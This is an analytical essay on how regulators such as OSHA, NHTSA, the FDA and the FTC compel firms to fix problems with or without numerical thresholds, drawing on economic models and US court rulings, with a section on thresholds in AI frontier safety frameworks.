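# Numerical performance thresholds and the power of oversight bodies to compel fixes

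## How an oversight body compels a fix, and where a number comes in

Oversight bodies, such as bank supervisors, drug regulators, workplace inspectors and vehicle-safety agencies, have legal authority to check what firms do and sell. Most can look for problems fairly freely, but ordering a firm to correct one is a separate legal act that usually depends on proof that the firm broke a requirement. Some requirements contain a number that the rule-maker set in advance, such as a maximum noise level on a factory floor. Others use words such as "safe" or "reasonable", and an agency or a court has to decide afterwards what those words required in the particular case. Whether an agency can still compel a fix when a requirement contains no number is an old problem in regulation. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, where laws and company policies contain plenty of numbers but few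 that a system can pass or fail.

### Pass marks, triggers and open standards

A performance threshold, or pass mark, is a value set before a test that a product's or firm's measured result must reach or stay under. For example, a driver over the blood-alcohol limit has committed an offence, however well they were driving. A trigger threshold is also numerical, but passing it only creates a duty and is not a violation. In many countries, a business must register for sales tax once its turnover passes a set amount. An open standard is a legal duty stated in words, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care. Agencies and courts decide afterwards, case by case, what it requires.

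The noise rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, has a trigger and a pass mark side by side. Under *Occupational noise exposure* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an average of 85 decibels over an eight-hour day obliges the employer to run a hearing programme, with noise monitoring, yearly hearing tests, training and free ear protection. An employer whose workshop averages 87 decibels has broken nothing so long as it runs the programme. Above an average of 90, it has to bring the exposure down. The rule also fixes how to measure (on the sound meter's A scale, at slow response) and how to add up a mixed day. If C is the time a worker spends at a given level and T the longest time the rule permits at that level, the exposure is over the limit when

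C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … > 1.

The rule permits four hours at 95 decibels or eight hours at 90. A worker who spends two hours at 95 and six at 90 has a total exposure of 2/4 + 6/8 = 1.25, which is above the limit of 1. The employer must then use "feasible" engineering or administrative controls, a term that is open to interpretation, and provide ear protection if those controls don't reduce the exposure enough.

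A rule can contain many numbers without having a pass mark, which determines who fails. Some numbers are only triggers, which determine who is covered. OSHA's *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, proposed in 2024, has two heat triggers, which a critical letter from the House Committee on Education and the Workforce (2024) gives as 80 and 90 degrees Fahrenheit. An employer would fail only if it did not take the protective measures required at those temperatures.

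### From a problem to an order

Vehicle recalls in the United States illustrate the steps well because the agency in charge enforces both numerical standards and an open standard through the same procedure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learns of problems from drivers' complaints, manufacturers' data, anonymous tips and social media. According to NHTSA's booklet for vehicle owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, its staff weigh the number of complaints and the severity of the outcomes against how many of the vehicles were built and how long they have been on the road. The booklet states that "there is no established number" of reports needed to open an investigation. Setting a number in advance would settle that question, but it might mean that a rare and deadly fault went uninvestigated until enough people had reported it.

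If a trend appears, investigators obtain crash, injury and warranty data from the manufacturer, and they generally resolve the matter within twelve months. If they believe a defect exists, they brief a panel of experts from across the agency. If the panel agrees, the agency sends a Recall Request Letter, which states a finding but is still only a request. The close equivalent in banking is a supervisory finding, in which an examiner tells a bank in writing that it must correct something, without issuing a formal legal order. Silicon Valley Bank had received a number of these findings before it failed in 2023. Between a finding and an order, a regulator can choose forbearance, which means delaying action or not acting on a problem it has found. A pass mark leaves the regulator that choice but makes it easier for outsiders to notice, because anyone who has the test result can tell that the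 firm failed and that no action followed.

Next the agency must show that a requirement was broken. It may rely on a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, which sets minimum performance for parts such as brakes, tyres, lights and air bags, or on the law's bar on safety-related defects, meaning those that pose an "unreasonable risk" to safety. If a standard sets a measured minimum, a failed test provides most of the proof. For a defect, the agency has to argue from frequency and severity that the risk is unreasonable. Past cases leave less to argue about when the fault is familiar. NHTSA lists sticking accelerator controls and cracking wheels as safety defects, and excessive oil consumption and faulty air conditioning as problems that do not count. The agency has no such precedent for a new kind of fault.

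The agency has the same power to issue the order whichever of these grounds it uses. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the Secretary of Transportation makes an initial decision, sends the manufacturer the information behind it and hears the manufacturer's answer before making a final decision. If the Secretary finally decides that the vehicle has a safety defect or does not comply with a standard, the Secretary "shall order" the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the fault. Both grounds are also subject to an exemption for faults the Secretary decides are "inconsequential" to safety, so even missing a numerical threshold does not guarantee a repair.

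The manufacturer can then challenge the order in a federal district court, and the agency can go to court to enforce it. Either way, the agency must prove its case with evidence that outweighs the manufacturer's. When the standard sets a required number for braking performance, the parties can still dispute whether the laboratory ran the test properly, but they have much less room to dispute how much braking is enough, because the agency set that number when it wrote the standard.

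Penalties come last, and they may be for something other than the original fault. NHTSA announced a $165 million civil penalty for Ford, the second largest in its history, under a consent order. The violations were recalling vehicles with defective rearview cameras too late and failing to supply accurate and complete recall information. Formal orders are rarer than the number of recalls suggests, because manufacturers make most recall decisions before NHTSA becomes involved. They presumably do so with the possibility of an order in mind, so a count of orders probably understates the effect of the power to issue them.

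### When there is no specific rule

Workplace heat shows how the same steps work when an agency has only an open standard. OSHA relies on the General Duty Clause, which obliges employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. In each case, OSHA must prove that the employer left workers exposed to a hazard, that the hazard was recognized, that it was serious enough to fall under the clause, and that it could feasibly have been eliminated or materially reduced. The agency relies heavily on expert witnesses to prove this, and it cannot require the employer to fix anything until it has proved the hazard. With a specific standard, OSHA would establish the hazard once, while writing the rule, instead of in every case.

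Proving a hazard without a specific standard can be hard. A temporary worker for A.H. Sturgill Roofing collapsed on his first day, in temperatures between 72 and 82 degrees Fahrenheit, and later died of complications from heat stroke. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Increased Bar for Establishing Existence of a Heat Hazard* recounts that an administrative law judge upheld OSHA's citation, but the commission that reviews such cases threw it out for insufficient evidence of a hazard. In its 2019 decision, the commission wrote that the failure to prove a hazard "illustrates the difficulty in addressing this issue in the absence of an OSHA standard".

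OSHA's inspection figures support the same conclusion, though less firmly than they seem to. Between April 2022 and June 2024, the agency carried out 5,038 inspections under a national heat programme. They led to 736 letters alerting employers to a hazard and 56 citations under the General Duty Clause, about one citation for every ninety inspections. But many of those workplaces may have had no serious hazard, and there are no comparable inspections under a federal heat standard. Besides, OSHA lacks a specific rule, which would not have to include a number. A rule requiring outdoor employers to provide shade and rest breaks would spare the agency much of what it must now prove, without setting a numerical threshold.

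OSHA has also been able to enforce the open standard, issuing at least 348 heat citations under the General Duty Clause between 1986 and 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Regulation of Employee Exposure to Heat*, updated in August 2026, reports that there is still no federal heat standard. It gives the example of Valley Produce Harvesting and Hauling, which OSHA cited in 2021 for exposing sugar-cane workers in Florida to excessive heat. OSHA assessed the maximum penalty of $136,532 and later settled for $81,919.20.

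### Who has to prove the case

In recalls and heat citations, the agency must prove something against a firm that is already in business. Other systems, such as the one for drugs, require the firm to obtain permission first. According to *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements* from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a drug maker must prove its product safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. The FDA has no authority to approve dietary supplements, however, and can generally act only once they are on the market. If the government wants to remove a supplement because it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury, the U.S. Code gives the government the burden of proof "on each element", and the court decides the issue afresh, without deferring to the agency.

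Both arrangements fit the default in US administrative law. The *Administrative Procedure Act* places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule or order, unless a statute provides otherwise. A firm that applies for a licence therefore has to justify its application, and an agency that seeks a recall or issues a citation has to justify that action.

For this reason, a missing number weakens enforcement after the fact more than it weakens approval before sale. If nobody has defined how much risk is unreasonable and competent experts disagree about the evidence, a drug regulator can withhold approval and ask for another trial, and the product stays off the market in the meantime. The applicant therefore has a strong reason to agree in advance on a test it can pass, including the endpoint, the outcome the regulator will use to judge the trial's success. An agency that must prove a violation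 has neither advantage. Doubt counts against its case, and the product may stay on sale during the legal dispute. Vague requirements also cause trouble in permission systems, where a reviewer may approve a drug on weak evidence or refuse a good one.

Legislators can shift some of the burden of proof without setting a numerical threshold. A supplement maker that uses a new ingredient must generally notify FDA at least 75 days before sale, and the law treats the product as adulterated if there is "inadequate information" to give reasonable assurance of its safety. The government still has to prove its case, but it only needs to show that the safety information is inadequate, which is much easier than proving the product dangerous. The Secretary of Health and Human Services may also declare a supplement an imminent hazard before holding a hearing, then begin the hearing promptly afterwards.

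### Thresholds in AI safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Many of these policies rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards or pause if a model shows a stated capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes the main types of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a framework requires more safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm, like aviation's limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour. The Forum considers this type the most directly linked to harm, but hard to apply to AI because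 historical data is lacking. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law or policy applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) pose systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the duties that follow, including risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents.

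Most of these thresholds are triggers. A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations has not failed a test, and neither has the workshop at 87 decibels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way of determining the scope of regulation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) calls compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" that does not govern what happens after training. Capability thresholds are more closely related to the danger, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they use capability as a proxy for risk and do not express the likelihood or severity of harm. Crossing one obliges the developer to add safeguards, but the threshold does not determine whether those safeguards are good enough, as a pass mark would have to.

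If nobody outside the firm has set an acceptable error rate, the firm's own documents may become the standard by default. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* imagines a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud, with no standard for how many false accusations are acceptable. When the system wrongly flags people, courts and regulators will look to the documents that the agency or its vendor wrote. Another remedy is to shift the burden of proof to the developer. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued for seriously considering a system in which frontier AI would need a regulator's approval.

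### A strong claim and a weaker one

The recall statute and the Valley Produce penalty are both evidence against the strong claim that an oversight body cannot compel a fix without a number set in advance. The statute provides for an order to remedy a defect even where the vehicle meets every numerical standard. But a statutory power may go unused, and a fine that the parties settled informally is neither a court ruling nor, strictly, a fix. The weaker claim is that an oversight body can compel a fix without such a number, but later, less often and with less certainty.

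One clear case would refute the strong claim: a firm resists an order based on an open standard, a court upholds the order, and the firm then carries it out. The weaker claim is harder to test because it requires comparing problems that had a pass mark with similar problems that did not, preferably under the same agency. Such comparisons are seldom clean, because rule-makers tend to write numbers for things that are easy to measure, and those things may be easier to get fixed whether or not a rule sets a number.

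## Theory: what a fixed number gains and what it costs

### When it pays to decide in advance

Rule-makers have an economic reason to set numerical thresholds for some hazards and leave others to open standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. Both need much the same information, such as how much noise damages hearing, so the choice is largely about when to pay for it. A rule costs more to write, because the rule-maker must do the research in advance and cover situations that may never arise. A standard costs more to apply, because each firm has to work out, perhaps with a lawyer, what a court would probably require, and the court has to examine the question again if a dispute arises.

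Whether a rule is cheaper than a standard therefore depends heavily on how often it is applied. Suppose a rule costs R more to write than a standard and saves s each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper overall once it has been applied more than R/s times. If R is $5 million and s is $10,000, that happens after 500 applications. These include every occasion on which a firm consults the law to decide what to do, as well as the few that end in court. The applications also have to be similar. If each factory needed its own noise limit, the rule-maker would have to repeat the research for every factory and would save very little.

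A pass mark is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but so is a requirement to provide shade, which contains no number. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. It is mainly simple rules that catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, though critics often make this objection to rules in general. OSHA's formula for mixed noise levels is a fairly detailed rule, and a court can apply an open standard crudely. When courts and agencies follow earlier decisions, a standard also gradually acquires the content of a rule, as the bar on vehicle defects has for cracking wheels.

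For rare and novel hazards, an open standard costs less than a fixed number, because setting the number means paying to study dangers that might never materialise, with little data to go on. But an accident can be rare even when the decisions behind it are common. Airliners seldom crash, yet engineers choose the same kinds of parts for thousands of aircraft, so detailed numerical requirements can still be worth the expense. The argument for waiting until a case arises is strongest when the legal question itself seldom comes up. It also assumes that society can withstand the first case and learn from it. If that case is a catastrophe, a court's ruling on what the firm should have done comes too late for the victims, and a bankrupt firm cannot compensate them. That is a reason to intervene before the harm occurs, though a regulator could do this by requiring firms to get permission, without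 setting a number.

### Why a regulator delays

Kaplow's comparison leaves aside whether the agency will want to enforce the law when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a well-informed government with the right aims can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by binding itself in advance. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If people do build there, dams and levees become worth their cost. People know this, so they build, and the government then pays to protect them. A promise not to protect them would change little, because the government would have good reason to break it. A law against building there would solve the problem.

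The algebra shows where the two approaches part. Let x₁ be what firms do at first, x₂ what they do later, π₂ the policy that the government adopts later, and S the benefit to society. A government that waits takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ for which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that binds itself in advance also counts the effect of π₂ on x₁, since firms act on what they expect. Its condition is

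(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on early behaviour, multiplied by that behaviour's value to society. The two policies coincide only if this term is zero. In bank supervision it probably isn't, because a bank that expects leniency has reason to take more risk. Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness does not cause the difference between the policies. The government that waits may take full account of the future, but it has no reason to consider how expectations of its policy shaped decisions firms have already made.

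Bank closures have the same structure. When the government insures deposits, a bank's owners keep the gains from a risky bet and the insurer bears much of the loss. The threat of closure discourages such bets only if the bank believes it. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, assumed that closing a bank harms society because its customers temporarily lose its services, and that the regulator must weigh this harm against the effect of closures on risk-taking. Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor (1995), in *The Economics of Bank Regulation*, a survey of the field, report that the regulator's best choice at the time of decision is not simply to close insolvent banks and keep solvent ones open. The best choice also depends on whether the regulator cares about everyone affected or only about the insurance bill.

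In a 1993 model by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, which the survey also describes, the regulator has a more personal reason to delay. The regulator can monitor the bank's first choice of investments and ask for a change. Later it decides how far the bank's capital (its assets minus what it owes depositors) may fall before it closes the bank. The best point for society is where the bank has so little capital left that it would gamble on an investment with a negative expected return. But the regulator also wants a reputation as a good monitor, and a closure suggests that its monitoring failed. It therefore closes banks later than it should, and banks take more risk from the start.

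Other models give further reasons. *Rules versus discretion in bank resolution* (Walther and White, 2015) considers regulators who can make a troubled bank's creditors absorb its losses. Using that power reveals bad news and may start a run, so regulators with discretion act too weakly. The best arrangement in their model allows discretion while public news is good and imposes rules once it turns bad. *Too Many to Fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer) finds that regulators have the most reason to rescue banks when many fail together, which encourages banks to take the same risks.

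Delay is not always a mistake. In one model by Bhattacharya and colleagues, forbearance is never optimal, but in another, which allows for bankruptcy costs and fresh capital, it sometimes is. The commitment argument also does not depend on a rule being numerical, and the flood-plain law contains no numbers. A duty to act within ninety days of a finding would bind a regulator even if the finding rested on judgement. A number that the regulator may waive commits it to very little, although outsiders can at least see that the regulator waived it.

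### The firm's choice to contest or comply

Even a determined regulator has to reckon with a firm that may fight the order. Suppose that the fix costs the firm 100 and contesting the order costs 10. If the firm loses, it must pay for the fix and a penalty of 30. With p as the probability that a court upholds the order, contesting costs the firm on average

10 + p × (100 + 30).

At a probability of 0.9, this comes to 127, more than the cost of the fix, so the firm complies. At 0.5 it comes to 75, and the firm fights. Fighting and complying cost the same at about 0.69. If a pass mark raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the regulator gets the fix without going to court.

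A larger penalty can have the same effect. The firm prefers to comply whenever the penalty exceeds (100 − 10)/p − 100, as the last column of the table shows.

| Probability that the order is upheld | Average cost of contesting, with a penalty of 30 | Penalty at which contesting costs as much as complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 127 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 101 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 42.5 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 800 |

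With even odds, a penalty of 100 instead of 30 raises the average cost of contesting to 110, and the firm complies even though the law is no clearer. The strong claim that an oversight body can compel nothing without a number is therefore false in this model. The model also doesn't require numbers to produce better odds than words. An open standard with plenty of precedent behind it might give a probability of 0.9, while a number with a disputed test method might give a lower one.

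Penalties are an imperfect substitute, however. The necessary penalty rises steeply as the odds fall, and statutes cap many penalties. The maximum penalty that OSHA imposed on Valley Produce would do little to deter a firm facing a fix that costs tens of millions. Large penalties also pressure firms that have done nothing wrong. If a court has a one-in-four chance of wrongly upholding an order against a sound product, a penalty of 300 makes contesting cost 110 on average, so the firm will pay 100 for an unnecessary fix. Courts may also refuse to punish a firm that had no fair notice of what the law required.

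The example leaves out bargaining and time. A firm facing even odds would accept any settlement that costs it less than 75, so an uncertain standard may produce a partial fix where the model predicts a contested case. OSHA's settlement with Valley Produce, at 60 per cent of the original penalty, is consistent with this, though the odds each side expected are unknown. The firm also gains from delay if it can postpone the fix while the case continues. Suppose each year of delay saves it 10 and the case lasts four years. Losing then costs 90 instead of 130, and even with a 0.9 probability of losing, contesting costs 91 on average, which is less than complying. A clearer number would hardly help, because even if the firm were certain to lose, contesting would cost it no more than complying. Daily penalties, or a duty to make the fix during the appeal, would remove the incentive to delay.

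The agency also weighs its odds in court. If its litigation budget is limited, it will tend to leave uncertain cases alone, so poor odds are one more reason for forbearance.

### How numbers go wrong

The best-known objection to numerical targets is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Suppose that a firm can raise its safety score by one point by spending $5 million on real improvements or $2 million on preparing for the test. When the score has no consequences, firms have little reason to prepare for the test, and a high score is good evidence of a safe product. Once the law requires ten more points, the cheapest way to comply is to spend $20 million on test preparation, which leaves the product as dangerous as before. Kydland and Prescott,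 following the economist Robert Lucas, made the related argument that people change how they make decisions when economic policy changes, so a model estimated under the old policy may mislead. Goodhart's objection is weaker where the measure is close to the harm. For example, a driver has few ways to lower a blood-alcohol reading except by drinking less or waiting.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. An agency sets them using the evidence available at the time and usually has to repeat rule-making to change them. A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. Measurements can also lag behind actual conditions. A bank's reported capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses, and accounting standards leave it some discretion in its reporting, so it may be in serious trouble before it falls below a capital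 threshold.

A firm that narrowly passes has a defence it might lack under an open standard. In the contest example, the probability that a court upholds an order against such a firm falls close to zero, so contesting costs the firm about 10 and it will refuse any improvement that costs more. A fixed number can therefore weaken the agency against firms that only just pass, even though it strengthens the agency against firms that fail. Legislators can avoid this by keeping an open standard alongside the number, as the recall statute does.

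Firms also have strong reasons to lobby over a number, since it may bind all of them for years. They know more than the agency about what compliance costs and can exaggerate the figure. Under an open standard that depends on what is "feasible", they can do the same case by case, in proceedings that attract less attention, so it isn't obvious which form of law is easier to influence. But a number that lobbying has made too lenient does more lasting damage, because firms that meet it can rely on it in court.

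A regulator that relies on a fixed number can also mistake bad luck for bad conduct. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, modelled a bank's financial position as the sum of its own effort, a shock that hits every bank and a shock that hits only that bank. The regulator sees only the total. If it closes every bank below a fixed level, a recession can push careful banks under that level and a boom can keep careless ones above it. The alternative is to close banks that fall a set distance below the industry average, which filters out the common shock. In the model, this relative rule costs taxpayers less for the same effort by banks. It still uses a number set in advance, but the level a bank must reach moves with the economy, so leniency in a recession is not always a sign of a weak regulator.

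### Whether the outcome can be measured

Performance-based regulation requires firms to achieve a result and lets them choose how. A design standard prescribes the means, such as a particular type of silencer on a machine. Montgomery and McLaughlin, writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, use a spectrum of standards from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and colleagues. The purest performance standard on it would be simply "Be safe", which is an open standard. Regulators set a number when they replace "safe" with something they can test. Firms can then meet the number while neglecting whatever the test leaves out, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

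Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, in *Performance-Based Regulation*, used a workshop on several agencies' experience to examine when performance standards can work. At a minimum, the regulator must be able to measure the result and attribute it to the firm, early enough to act on it. Rare catastrophes do not meet this condition. If a system has run n times without a failure, and the runs are independent and alike, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million uses, the regulator would need about three million uses without one. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warned against treating performance standards as a panacea, though he did not reject them, and urged decision makers to examine how they would enforce each alternative and what unintended consequences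 it might have.

One alternative is to regulate how firms manage their hazards. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analysed rules that require firms to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it, as many food-safety rules do. This approach suits industries where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for a single required design. An inspector can prove a violation without an outcome number by showing that the firm had no plan or ignored the one it had. Proving that a plan was inadequate is much harder, and the same difficulty is likely to arise with frontier safety frameworks, which have a similar form.

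### What each theory predicts

If rule-makers weigh costs as Kaplow did, they will set numbers for common, similar cases, and agencies that rely on open standards will win cases more easily as precedents build up. OSHA issued heat citations for decades without a heat standard, which fits the first prediction poorly. However, Kaplow was asking which form of law is preferable, not which form an agency manages to adopt.

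The commitment models predict the longest delays where action would be costly or embarrassing for the regulator, for example when many banks are in trouble at once. A numerical threshold should shorten the delay if the law requires the regulator to act when it is crossed, but make little difference if the regulator may waive that requirement. Equally long delays under both arrangements would count against the commitment argument, unless the legal requirement was not enforced in practice.

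According to the contest model, firms will fight when the requirement is unclear and the fix is expensive compared with the penalty. High enough penalties should make open standards about as effective as numerical thresholds. Court records are a poor guide to an agency's chances of compelling a fix, because the parties tend to settle the clear cases. An agency that wins only half its trials may still get fixes from nearly all the firms it pursues.

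Goodhart's law predicts that results will bunch just on the passing side of a threshold, and that test results will improve faster than real performance. That gap should be widest where the test least resembles ordinary use. If actual harm falls as quickly as test results improve, this objection fails for that threshold. For catastrophes too rare to measure, Coglianese and Lazer's analysis suggests that regulators will find it easier to compel plans and procedures than results.

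## Court rulings on orders that rest on no number

In the contest model, a firm's choice to fight or comply depends on how likely a court is to uphold the order. US court rulings show that this probability is not always close to zero when the requirement contains no number, which contradicts the strong claim. The rulings are easy to misread because people often confuse three questions: whether a legal duty may be vague, whether a firm may be penalized for breaking a vague duty, and whether an order to a particular firm may be vague. Courts readily accept vague duties in economic regulation, allow penalties if the firm could have foreseen that its conduct might be unlawful, and are strictest about the wording of orders.

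### Vague duties

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair" business practices. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it. Under the current statute, a practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Banking law's ban on "unsafe or unsound" practices is similarly open-ended.

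In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether such a duty was too vague to apply to computer security. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security measures the law required. The court had "little trouble" rejecting this argument. It read the statute as calling for a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security. A civil law on economic activity fails for vagueness only if it amounts to no standard at all, and a company has no right to a rule precise enough to eliminate every close call.

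The facts made this an easy case for the FTC. The agency alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, left some card data unencrypted and let at least one hotel use "micros" as both user name and password. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of these practices, and had brought a very similar complaint against another company. A firm with mediocre security and no history of attacks would have had a better argument. The ruling established only that the case could go ahead, because it came early in the lawsuit, when the court had to take the FTC's allegations as true. Wyndham settled later that year and accepted an order that relied on audits against the payment-card industry's security standard.

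In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a more direct demand for a number. The challengers argued that Congress could not let an agency collect money for telephone and internet subsidies without setting a numerical limit on the amount. The Court held that limits expressed in words were enough. The ruling makes it harder to argue that a duty is invalid simply because it contains no number, although the case concerned how much power Congress may give an agency, not what a firm must know before it is punished.

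### Fair notice before punishment

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids before it punishes anyone. *General Electric v. EPA* (1995) is a leading case applying this doctrine to regulatory agencies. General Electric used a solvent to clean toxic chemicals out of old electrical transformers, then distilled the solvent to reuse most of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its disposal rules as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed that the rules could be read this way. It still threw out the fine and the finding of a violation, because a company reading the rules in good faith could not have identified the EPA's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". The company could not use this defence for anything it did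 after learning of the interpretation.

An agency can also lose in court when it applies a new policy to past conduct. The Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012) concerned two swear words at live award shows on Fox and about seven seconds of nudity in an ABC police drama. When the programmes aired in 2002 and 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treated brief and isolated material more leniently than repeated material. In 2004 it announced that even one fleeting swear word could be indecent, and it applied this new approach to the earlier broadcasts. It fined ABC and its affiliated stations nearly $1.24 million. The Court set the orders aside for lack of notice. It noted, among other things, that the FCC had previously described thirty seconds of nude buttocks in another broadcast as "very brief" and not punishable in context.

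The government argued that Fox had no grounds for complaint because it had paid no fine. The Court disagreed, since the FCC could use the finding to increase a later penalty and the publicity could damage Fox's reputation. The ruling matters for regulators that hope to avoid fair-notice problems by publishing a finding without a fine. But the decision was narrow. The Court did not strike down the indecency policy, and it left the FCC free to apply or revise it.

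The Supreme Court also said that a rule is vague if nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove, but not if that fact is clear and merely hard to prove. OSHA lost the roofing case for lack of proof, so fair notice was not at issue.

A rule can set a numerical threshold and still fail to give fair notice. In *United States v. Chrysler* (1998), the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a recall of cars whose seat-belt anchorages had failed NHTSA's strength test. The standard specified the force the anchorages had to withstand but did not make clear where testers should place the block that applied it. Chrysler's cars had passed with the block in a different position from the one NHTSA used. The court held that the agency could not order a recall without fair notice of the test procedure. The fair-notice doctrine can therefore block orders to fix a product as well as fines.

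Most of these disputes never reach a judgment. Mintz (2016), a law professor writing about the EPA, argued that ambiguous regulations can rule out enforcement altogether or weaken the agency's position in settlement negotiations. The contest model predicts the same when the agency's odds of winning fall.

### LabMD and the wording of orders

The best support for the strong claim comes from the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal information of 9,300 people, including social security numbers and laboratory test codes. Tiversa, a data-security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD declined,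 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

The FTC's 2013 complaint covered much more than LimeWire. It listed seven general failings, such as poor staff training and outdated operating systems, and alleged that "taken together" they amounted to unreasonable security. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision. They ordered LabMD to establish and maintain a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The order was to last at least twenty years, although LabMD had already stopped operating.

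The appeals court vacated the order after considering how the FTC would enforce it. In the court's hypothetical, the agency alleges that LabMD has disobeyed because its programme lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The order does not mention x, so the judge has no basis for choosing between them, and the FTC cannot prove disobedience by the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge orders LabMD to add x anyway, the judge has rewritten the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The FTC could then seek more measures in the same way, until the court was in effect running the company. The penalty for disobedience could reach $41,484 per violation, or per day for a continuing one, and the court held that an order with such consequences must be specific.

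Part of this reasoning is open to question, because judges and juries in negligence trials regularly choose between experts who disagree about what was reasonable. However, those trials decide who should pay for past harm. Contempt punishes a firm for disobeying an instruction, so it is fair to require that the firm could have worked out what the instruction was.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, and considered only whether the FTC could enforce the order. It did not rule on the company's complaint that the law was too vague. Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD In Challenge To FTC Data Security Enforcement* pointed out that the ruling also left the limits of the FTC's authority over data security unresolved. The decision is therefore compatible with *Wyndham*, where the court considered the duty and had no order before it.

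In LabMD v. FTC, the Eleventh Circuit did not require a number. It wrote that if the complaint had been limited to the unauthorised installation of LimeWire, the FTC might have obtained a narrow and easily enforceable order to eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorised programs. Such an order would contain no measured value, but an inspector could check compliance by trying to install a program on a LabMD computer.

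The law firm Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that the ruling put the enforceability of most of the FTC's existing data-security settlements in doubt, because they contained similar wording. The agency responded to the ruling by writing more detailed orders, with requirements such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

The Supreme Court ruled similarly on permits in *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025). The city's permit to discharge treated sewage into the Pacific listed many specific duties, but also made the city responsible if its discharges contributed to a breach of water-quality standards. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Clean Water Act does not authorise such "end-result" requirements. The EPA must work out what a discharger has to do and put that in the permit. The Court rejected the city's broader argument, which would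 have ruled out many requirements expressed in words, so regulators can still require particular operating practices without setting a numerical limit. Because the decision interprets the Clean Water Act rather than the Constitution, it does not bind agencies that work under other laws.

### Vehicle defects with no fixed failure count

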